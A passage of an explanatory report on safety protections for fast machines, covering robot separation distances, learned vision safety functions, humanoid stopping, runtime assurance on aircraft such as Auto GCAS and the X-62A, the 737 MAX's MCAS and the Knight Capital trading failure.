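| Sh | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
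| Sr | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| Ss | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor notices | 0.10 m |
| Zd | Uncertainty about the person's position | 0.08 m |
| Zr | Uncertainty about the robot's position | 0.02 m |
| Sp | Protective separation distance | 1.09 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025), designers who cannot measure a person's speed must assume 1.6 metres a second, or 2.0 when the person is within half a metre. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses a lower speed, 0.8 metres a second, because its workspace is small. In the example, that would shorten the distance to 0.77 metres,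 too little if someone came in at an ordinary walk.

### What half a second costs

Suppose the factory replaces the robot's simple sensor with a learned vision system that takes half a second longer to recognise a person. Both the person and the robot keep moving during the delay, so the total distance increases by (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.5 = 1.3 metres, from 1.09 to 2.39 metres.

If the arm can reach 1 metre in every direction, half a second of decision time increases the radius of the protected circle from 2.09 to 3.39 metres. The circle then covers about 36 square metres of factory floor instead of 14. A human supervisor who needed 2 seconds to press a stop button would add 5.2 metres to the distance.

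Slowing the robot would not restore the original distance. With a reaction time of 0.6 seconds, the person covers 0.96 metres before braking begins. With the 0.2 metres of allowances, the total is 1.16 metres, which is more than the original distance even if the robot is barely moving.

Sending the video to a distant data centre has a similar effect. In *Closing the latency gap*, Gaganam (2026), the founder of a company that sells on-site processors, puts the typical delay at 100 to 200 milliseconds and calculates that an arm moving at 2 metres a second would travel 20 to 40 centimetres in that time. The calculation leaves out the person's movement; if someone were approaching the arm at 1.6 metres a second, the gap would shrink by 36 to 72 centimetres.

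The calculation has to use the longest possible delay, which is hard to establish for a learned system. Bricher and Müller tested several vision networks by having the robot's controller flash a lamp and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the lamp flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system then had to go through most of its processing twice. Each test lasted 300 seconds, and as with the pendulum's network, the longest delay measured is not an upper limit. Bricher and Müller say the figure needs extra margin for hardware faults and irregular communication.

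### The case for graded responses

Large protected areas also cause unnecessary stops, because people walk through them on their way elsewhere. In a survey of German robot integrators, 75 per cent said that safety standards limited the performance of robots working with people (cited in Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*).

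A learned system could respond less abruptly. Gaganam proposes a processor that tracks a worker's posture and detects slow or erratic movements that may indicate fatigue. It would then reduce the robot's maximum acceleration from 5 to 2 metres per second squared, give the worker more room and lower the motors' force. The fail-safe computer would still handle the certified stops. Gaganam reports no test results for the proposal.

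Laser scanners can't tell a person from a trolley, or a hand from a head. Bricher and Müller used networks that can, and slowed the robot enough that if it hit the nearest part of the body, the force and pressure would stay within the limits. In a screw-driving task, this cut the time per cycle by up to 15 per cent compared with conventional safety equipment. They describe the system as a feasibility study, "not a certified or deployable safety system", and the experiments involved few people and only one kind of task.

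Fixed rules can also produce graded responses. The robots that Bajrami and colleagues studied stop when a person crosses an inner boundary, run at full speed when nobody is inside an outer one, and change speed in proportion to the distance in between. With boundaries at 1.1 and 2.1 metres, a robot would run at half speed when a person is 1.6 metres away. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate rule, also written by hand, in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. Ordinary monitoring assumes that a person moves at a constant speed, which causes needless stops. Their rule also accounts for the person's acceleration, and predicts how close the person and robot would come if the robot began its worst-case stop now. Much of the benefit of a graded response may therefore be available without a trained network, and learning mainly adds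 recognition.

### Why certification is difficult

A learned safety function is also hard to approve because it relies on recognition. A network that misclassifies a person as a trolley may let the robot keep moving at full speed, whereas a scanner that treats a trolley as a person stops the robot unnecessarily. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the network makes such errors less than once in a million hours, a manufacturer would need about 3 million hours without one, or 342 robots running continuously for a year. A large company could manage that, but the test would cover only the lighting, clothing and postures that occurred during it, and retraining the network would weaken the test's value as evidence.

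For now, learned systems can most easily help where they have no authority over when the robot stops. Bajrami and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer research institute in Stuttgart, installed a camera unit beside working robots at two companies. Its learned software tracked people over several shifts and distinguished those working with the robot from those passing by. A program then replayed the recorded movements against several possible protected areas and estimated how much time each would lose to unnecessary stops and to running the robot more slowly.

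The smallest area is not necessarily the best, because shrinking the area can mean slowing the robot. If the factory in the worked example cut the distance from 1.09 to 0.90 metres without making the robot brake harder, the robot's top speed would have to fall from 1.0 to about 0.78 metres a second, by the formula. This would be worthwhile only if the smaller area prevented many stops, and nobody knows how many it would prevent until the robot is in use.

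At one of the companies, the program proposed reducing the distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9 per cent across the two companies. A safety engineer reviewed each proposal, and an ordinary laser scanner could still stop the robot. Every area the program could propose already satisfied the separation rule, so a camera error could waste time but not make the robot less safe. The companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise. The camera system would itself have to meet the standards for safety equipment if it adjusted the area while the robot was running, and Bajrami and colleagues expect that to be considerably harder.

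The learned system here acted over several shifts, which fits the claim that learned systems can make the slower decisions. But the arrangement had more to do with certification than speed, since a camera that responded in 10 milliseconds would have faced the same obstacle. Only two companies would test even the slow version, partly because of concerns about privacy, and both were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed inspection.

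### Robots that fall when the power fails

Cutting the power makes a conventional robot arm safe, but it makes a walking humanoid fall over. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". The closest a balancing robot can get to a safe state is standing still, which requires its sensors, computer and motors to keep working.

The study used a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, which detects anyone who breaks a row of light beams, guarded the open side. It was connected to a fail-safe computer, so detection and decision used the same kind of certified equipment as an ordinary robot. But instead of opening two contactors, the computer sent the robot a wireless request to stop. Software running on an ordinary computer on the robot passed the request to the balancing controller. A fixed rule could trigger the request, but only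 the balancing controller could carry out the stop, and nobody has established how often that controller fails.

The robot also has to stop gently enough not to fall. If the stop request arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still. The stopping time therefore depends on where the robot is in its stride, and the separation distance must allow for the longest stopping time.

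| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain | 11 ms |
| Input to the fail-safe computer | 4–10 ms |
| Decision | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms |
| Reception by the robot | 5–20 ms |
| Coming to a balanced stop | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum if the wireless message takes its usual 39 milliseconds. The message can take up to 192 milliseconds before the robot treats the connection as lost and stops by itself, and a delay that long would bring the total to nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second would cover 2 metres in that time, more than the width of the workspace. The decision takes at most 40 milliseconds of the total, so a faster computer would hardly shorten the distance.

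In 12 trials, the team interrupted the wireless connection or the fail-safe computer in four ways. The robot came to a balanced stop every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but with only 12 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Learning may be useful for the protection itself. Ding and colleagues describe a neural network that predicts whether a humanoid can still reach a stable stop and intervenes before that becomes impossible. Such a network could reduce falls, but it produces a probability rather than a guarantee, so it does not supply the failure rate that certification requires. The alternative is to keep people out of reach of a falling robot, behind a barrier if necessary. Cutting the power would then be acceptable again, but the robot would no longer be working beside people.

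No finished standard covers robots that need active control to stay balanced. ISO lists a standard for them, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft on which consultation has begun. According to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, development started in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication around mid-2028. A parallel European project, DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, began in January 2026.

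The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid in someone's home, one of the uses Figure intends for its robots. A second part will cover installing balancing robots for particular tasks.

### Standards and law on learned safety functions

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at any safety integrity level above the lowest, and it gives no method for approving a trained network that recognises people. A network used in a safety function must still meet the standard's general requirements, which, as Bricher and Müller point out, include proof of the software's worst-case running time.

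Newer documents address the subject directly. ISO/IEC (2024), in a technical report called TR 5469, covers three uses of AI:

- inside a safety function;
- in equipment that a conventional safety function protects;
- in designing safety functions.

The camera unit at the two companies is closest to the last of these, and the learned controllers at the chemical plants belong to the second. The report describes risks and methods, but it is guidance and sets no requirements, according to the testing company Nemko.

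Its planned successor is TS 22440, a series of technical specifications. According to the British standards body BSI, the series has the same three-part scope, with specific detail on machine learning. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

European law allows learned safety functions, but manufacturers cannot approve them on their own. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the Machinery Regulation, an outside body must carry out the stricter assessment of "self-evolving" safety components. The rule applies however quickly the component has to act. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and as Intertek notes, most machine learning in use finished its training before deployment. If the term covers only systems that keep learning after deployment,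 the rule would exempt most of the systems it seems meant to cover.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component in the AI Act, the EU's general AI law. An AI system counts as one if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems meant only to improve performance or convenience do not have a safety function. Fraunhofer's camera unit would probably fall outside the definition, since the scanner still protects people if the camera fails. Gaganam's processor is harder to classify, because it would slow the robot partly to protect a tired worker. Even if it were called a productivity tool, it would still count as a safety component if its failure could injure someone.

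The same amendment moved most of the technical rules for AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission's deadline for adding them falls more than 18 months after the outside assessments become compulsory. Until the new standards exist, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. Those standards are also late, which the EU gave as a reason for postponing its rules on high-risk AI. EUROGIP points out that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in the meantime, so a manufacturer could still seek approval for a learned safety component. The assessor would have to judge it without a European machinery standard for AI.

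## Aircraft: automatic recovery from dives, and the Boeing 737 MAX

Cutting the power does not make a flying aircraft or a walking humanoid safe. The aircraft's protection system has to take over the controls and fly a manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, such as level flight well above the ground. The Simplex architecture, one of a family of methods called runtime assurance, is a common way to do this.

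### How Simplex works

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains the design. A primary controller, which can be a person, a neural network or complicated software, normally flies the aircraft. Nobody has to prove that it is safe. A backup controller can perform a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified. A monitor checks whether the aircraft is nearing the point where the backup could no longer save it. If it is, a switch gives control to the backup. The pendulum of Nesti and colleagues used the same arrangement on a small scale.

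Safety then depends only on the monitor, the switch and the backup, so engineers can retrain or replace the primary controller without verifying the protection again. But the original Simplex design covers only faults in the primary controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system could crash the monitor or the backup and leave the machine unprotected.

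The backup manoeuvre can be learned instead of fixed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which unverified controllers, including neural networks, propose the backup manoeuvre. The system checks each proposal as it runs, and if the newest one fails, it can follow the last one that passed. In simulated groups of F-16 fighters, this prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Engineers must verify the check in advance, but not the controllers that propose the manoeuvre.

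### When to switch

A system can be within its limits but no longer able to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to detect the edge of the recoverable states, those from which the backup can still keep the system within its limits.

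It also has to switch before the system reaches that edge, because the primary controller stays in charge until the backup takes effect. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the system can change and the time between checks. With the other delays included, the condition for switching is:

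distance to the edge of the recoverable region ≤ fastest approach to the edge × (time between checks + computing + switching + response of the controls)

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres a second and its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the delays add up to 0.3 seconds, it travels another 6 metres before braking, so the monitor should switch 31 metres from the wall. But a faulty primary controller might be accelerating the car at 3 metres per second squared during those 0.3 seconds. The car would then start braking at 20.9 metres a second and need 33.4 metres in total to stop. A monitor designed for a steady speed during the delays would switch more than 2 metres too late.

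A monitor that switches much earlier would interrupt the primary controller needlessly, causing harm similar to that of spurious trips in a chemical plant. How closely engineers can set the switching point depends on how well they know the recoverable region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this knowledge as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. Engineers can calculate the region in advance, which makes it quick to use, but the result is often too cautious for a complicated machine. Alternatively, the computer can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the present state at every check. This works better in changing surroundings, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends.

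### When to hand control back

If the backup returns control as soon as the danger ends, a primary controller with the same bad goal may head straight for the limit again, and control could pass rapidly back and forth. Designers can prevent this by setting a separate condition for returning control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the backup to stay in charge long enough to stabilise the machine. Other systems wait for a person to examine the problem and reset them.

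Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) write in *Dynamic Simplex* that most designs never return control automatically from the backup. They note that the return is not urgent, because the backup is keeping the machine safe. Their system uses a quick estimate to decide when to switch to the backup and a slower search through possible futures to decide when to switch back, so response time is a good guide to the division of authority here. A penalty discourages repeated switching, but it applies only to the return, since discouraging a switch to the backup could cause an accident. In simulated driving, the method led to fewer collisions and better performance than the alternatives they tested.

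Training can also discourage a primary controller from relying on its backup. In *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022) simulated a car turning left across traffic and penalised its learned controller whenever a fixed rule triggered emergency braking.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The best-tested example in aircraft is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since late 2014, which protects human pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, become disoriented or concentrate on a target for too long. In this system, the pilot is treated as the unproven primary controller.

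The system works in four steps:

1. It combines the aircraft's position and motion with a stored map of the terrain.
2. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now.
3. If that path meets the terrain, plus a safety buffer, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
4. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

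An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second loses 125 metres of height every second. Assume that 1.5 seconds pass before the pull-up takes effect.

| Stage | Calculation | Height lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 250 × sin 30° × 1.5 | 190 m |
| Pull-up | 250² × (1 − cos 30°) ÷ (4 × 9.81) | 210 m |
| Total | | 400 m |

The second calculation uses 4 g because gravity cancels roughly 1 g of the 5. The recovery must therefore begin at about 400 metres plus a margin. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, it would have to begin at about 1,120 metres. If the system only warned the pilot, who then needed 3 seconds to react before the same delay and pull-up, the warning in the 30-degree dive would have to come 375 metres higher.

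The margin cannot be very large, because a pilot who is flying low on purpose would find early interventions intolerable. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. (The delay assumed above is also 1.5 seconds, but it is a different quantity.) In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft descends another 190 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the recovery should begin between 590 and 400 metres. The allowance for errors in the map and the aircraft's position has to fit within that range.

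One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system stays inactive during landing and refuelling, and at speeds too low for the manoeuvre. It must also stay inactive if a part it depends on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

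Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one themselves, reduce the safety buffer for low flying, or switch the system off. They have much more freedom than British reactor operators, who must not be able to negate a correct safety action. A pilot may have good reason to fly close to the ground, and the off switch helped pilots trust the system. But a disoriented pilot could misuse the override, so the protection is strongest when the pilot is unconscious and cannot interfere.

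In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The student's instructor, in another aircraft, radioed orders to recover as the F-16 passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognised the danger in time but had no control over the student's aircraft. Popular Science reports two other cases, over Nevada, in which the system took over about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to complete it.

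Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, whose count is the latest available and appears in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026). The true total may be higher, because Lockheed Martin's page gives the same figures but describes installations planned for 2019 and 2020 as still to come. Israel will soon fit the system to its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will add it to two types of aircraft.

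According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If those were a fair sample of real dives, the failure rate would be below about 0.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of the F-16's fatal crashes into terrain.

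### Learned pilots on the X-62A

In late 2022, the US Air Force and DARPA, the American military's research agency, began letting learned agents fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. They kept the aircraft's existing protection, a set of "safety trips" first proven in the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, the trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the learned agent, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad" at first, and then they slowly improve.

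In September 2023, the learned agents flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights and speeds of 1,200 miles an hour, with the aircraft less than half a mile apart. Two aircraft closing head-on at that speed from half a mile would meet in 1.5 seconds, so a safety pilot alone would have been weak protection against a sudden bad command. The safety pilots could disconnect the agents at any time, but Edwards Air Force Base says they never had to during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the result is classified.

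Speed only partly explains the division of authority at Edwards. The learned agent made the quick flying decisions, the fixed limits reacted just as quickly, and the safety pilot took over once the aircraft was stable. The limits had priority because engineers had decades of experience with them and much less with the agents. DARPA (2023) reported that the agents' earlier flights had differed in some respects from the simulations.

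A human backup also needs extra room to act. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network flies an aircraft in formation with another. Fixed rules prevent collisions, and a safety pilot watches, ready to take control. The plan keeps extra space between the aircraft so that a pilot has time to recover if the test exceeds its safety limits.

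Switching abruptly to a backup is not the only option. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that blends the two controllers' commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The share λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from its limits and rises to 1 at the edge of the recoverable region. It equals e^(−βh), where h is the remaining margin and β sets how sharply the backup takes over. With β set to 1, the pilot keeps 95 per cent of the command at a margin of 3 and 63 per cent at a margin of 1. Control returns gradually as the pilot turns away from the limit, without a separate decision to hand it back.

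In September 2024, the team tested the system on the X-62A with a human pilot who tried to break its limits. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The system completed all 14 test points, keeping the aircraft between its altitude floor and ceiling and out of a forbidden area. The force on the aircraft briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complex way than the mathematical model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Giving the backup a larger share of control would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. These flights did not test the system with a learned agent. In an earlier simulation, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a related filter to keep an X-62A within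 its limits while a trained network flew it.

Learned agents have since flown more demanding tasks. In *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, D'Urso (2026) reports that the X-62 used an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times over eight flights. In *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*, Bennet (2026) says the aircraft followed the agents' commands within limits set by its users. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. In *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, D'Urso (2026) says the pilot on board can change between human and AI control with one switch.

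### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a fixed rule, with no learned part, that caused accidents. Boeing added it because larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor indicated a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

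Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about 9 seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control column, which also move the stabiliser. But if the sensor still reported a high angle, MCAS could start again 5 seconds after they released the switches. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

An earlier version of MCAS was safer. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, according to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). That version could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, and it needed both a high g-force and a high angle of attack to activate. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, it raised the limit on stabiliser movement and dropped the g-force condition, so one false angle-of-attack reading was enough to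 trigger it.

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with a false activation of MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had assumed they would recognise the problem and correct it immediately (*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, 2019). According to the House report, federal guidance allowed 4 seconds for this. In a Boeing simulator, one test pilot took more than 10 seconds and judged the result catastrophic. MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in 4 seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in 10.

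According to the NTSB, Boeing's simulator tests also reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor fault that would cause it. In flight, the false angle-of-attack reading also set off alerts about airspeed and altitude and shook the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots had to work out which of these mattered. The nuclear industry's thirty-minute rule is meant to allow for this kind of early confusion.

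The Indonesian investigators' final report (2019) describes two flights of the same Lion Air aircraft with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On 28 October 2018, a crew with an extra pilot in the cockpit took more than three minutes to identify the stabiliser as the problem and switch off its electric motor, and then reached Jakarta safely. The next morning, a different captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

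The captain had repeatedly done roughly what Boeing assumed a pilot would do. Each correction took seconds, but MCAS started again because the false reading remained. Only switching off the motor would have stopped it, but the pilots first had to work out what was wrong, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual.

After the accident, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to switch off the motor. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched it off after another false reading. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the stabiliser made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The crew switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. In their final report (2022), the Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB agreed that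 MCAS was a cause but said the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's actions. In the NTSB's view, the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, including controlling the aircraft's speed.

Even if the NTSB is right, a protection is a poor safeguard against human error if pilots must respond quickly and almost perfectly to its errors. MCAS and Auto GCAS were both fixed, automatic and fast, but their designers treated bad information very differently.

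| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Predicted recovery path meets the terrain map | One high sensor reading |
| If an input fails | Monitors keep it inactive | Nothing compared the two sensors |
| When it stops | The aircraft will clear the ground | It reaches 2.5 degrees or the pilot trims, but it can restart |
| What pilots knew | Training, a cockpit display and an off switch | The manual did not mention it |

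MCAS followed its rule on both fatal flights, so verifying beforehand that it would follow the rule would not have prevented the crashes. The rule was simple enough to check, but the check would also have had to cover a false sensor reading and the pilots' response to it. A learned controller with a good monitor, such as the X-62A's, may therefore be safer than a fixed rule without one.

The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020 with a revised MCAS. The new version compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a set amount. It acts only once each time the angle becomes high, and it can move the stabiliser only as far as pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. Staying off is a reasonable response to doubtful data because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. The same response would be riskier for the resin plant's interlock, because ignoring a disputed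 temperature reading could lose the tank.

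## Knight Capital: forty-five minutes of unintended trading

For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, software at the American trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered. Like the original MCAS, the software was hand-written and had no learned part. The firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, set out the sequence of events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

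### The server missed in the update

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. For a 1,000-share order, for example, the router might send ten orders of 100, after which it had to stop.

The fault took nine years to develop:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
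2. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that counted how many shares the router had already traded for each parent order. Without that count, Power Peg would never stop sending child orders. Nobody retested it.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on.
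4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check.

When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router did not receive this information. The router produced about 4 million trades from 212 parent orders, an average of nearly 19,000 per order.

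From about 8:01, customer orders for pre-market trading caused an internal system to send Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The e-mails gave the firm almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it did any harm, about three times the period in the nuclear industry's thirty-minute rule.

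### What people saw and did

The surplus shares went into an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router and could not stop it.

Senior staff saw a large position growing in this account when the market opened. Their monitoring program, PMON, showed trades only after they had happened. It gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected shares from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position had come from.

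Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that some Knight employees and NYSE officials noticed the erratic orders within minutes and alerted Knight's managers. A press report quoted on Slashdot says the exchange telephoned at about 9:35 and called several times before deciding to shut the firm off. If so, people took about 5 of the 45 minutes to detect the problem, and most of the rest to diagnose it and decide what to do.

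Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Flagged orders that reached those servers then started Power Peg there too. If the eight servers shared the orders equally, this exposed eight times as many new orders to the fault.

The old code had been harmless only while no orders carried the flag. Removing the update restored that code while orders still carried the flag, so returning to the previous version, a common and seemingly safe response to a bad update, was unsafe here.

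Reversing the trades afterwards was mostly impossible too. According to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*, the incident affected some 148 stocks, and the NYSE cancelled trades in only six. (The SEC later counted 154 affected stocks.)

### The cost of each second

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. Together these positions came to $6.65 billion. Over 2,700 seconds, that gives the following averages:

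- Trades: 4 million ÷ 2,700 ≈ 1,500 a second
- Positions: $6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 ≈ $2.5 million a second
- Loss: $460 million ÷ 45 ≈ $10 million a minute

The last figure is only an average. Knight's loss became final when it sold the shares, according to *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (The New York Times, 2012). The firm first estimated the loss at $440 million, more than its second-quarter revenue of $289 million.

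At the average rate, the account would have reached its $2 million limit in about 0.8 seconds. If Knight had connected the limit to order entry, the router might have stopped about a second after the fault began. This is a rough estimate from the totals in the order, not a finding by the SEC. The real rate varied. The Daily Beast's *How Wall Street Computers Almost Killed Knight Trading* reports that volume on the NYSE was six times the average at 9:58 and normal 17 minutes later. Even if the positions had grown at a hundredth of the average rate, they would have reached the limit in 81 seconds.

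The table applies the formula for exposure before stopping, assuming a steady rate and a loss of about 7 per cent of the positions, as in the actual incident.

| Router stopped after | Trades | Positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,500 | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 5 seconds | 7,400 | $12 million | $0.9 million |
| 5 minutes | 440,000 | $740 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

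The estimated losses for the early stops are probably too high, because smaller trades would have moved prices less. Knight's trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10 per cent.

### The market access rule

A US regulation already required the missing connection. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a firm that trades directly on an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to reject two kinds of order:

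- orders that would take a customer or the firm itself over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others.

The firm must control these checks itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Checking orders before they leave the firm matters because a faulty program can place a huge number of them before anyone notices. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC considered a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to notice, as a person watching a screen easily could, the program has placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

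One commenter on the proposal wanted to count only completed trades and block further orders once those trades exceeded the limit. The SEC refused because orders already sent can become trades before anyone can cancel them. Suppose a firm with a $2 million limit has bought $1.5 million of shares and has another $1 million of orders waiting. Its completed trades are within the limit, but if all the waiting orders go through, it will hold $2.5 million. A check that also counted waiting orders would have blocked the last $500,000.

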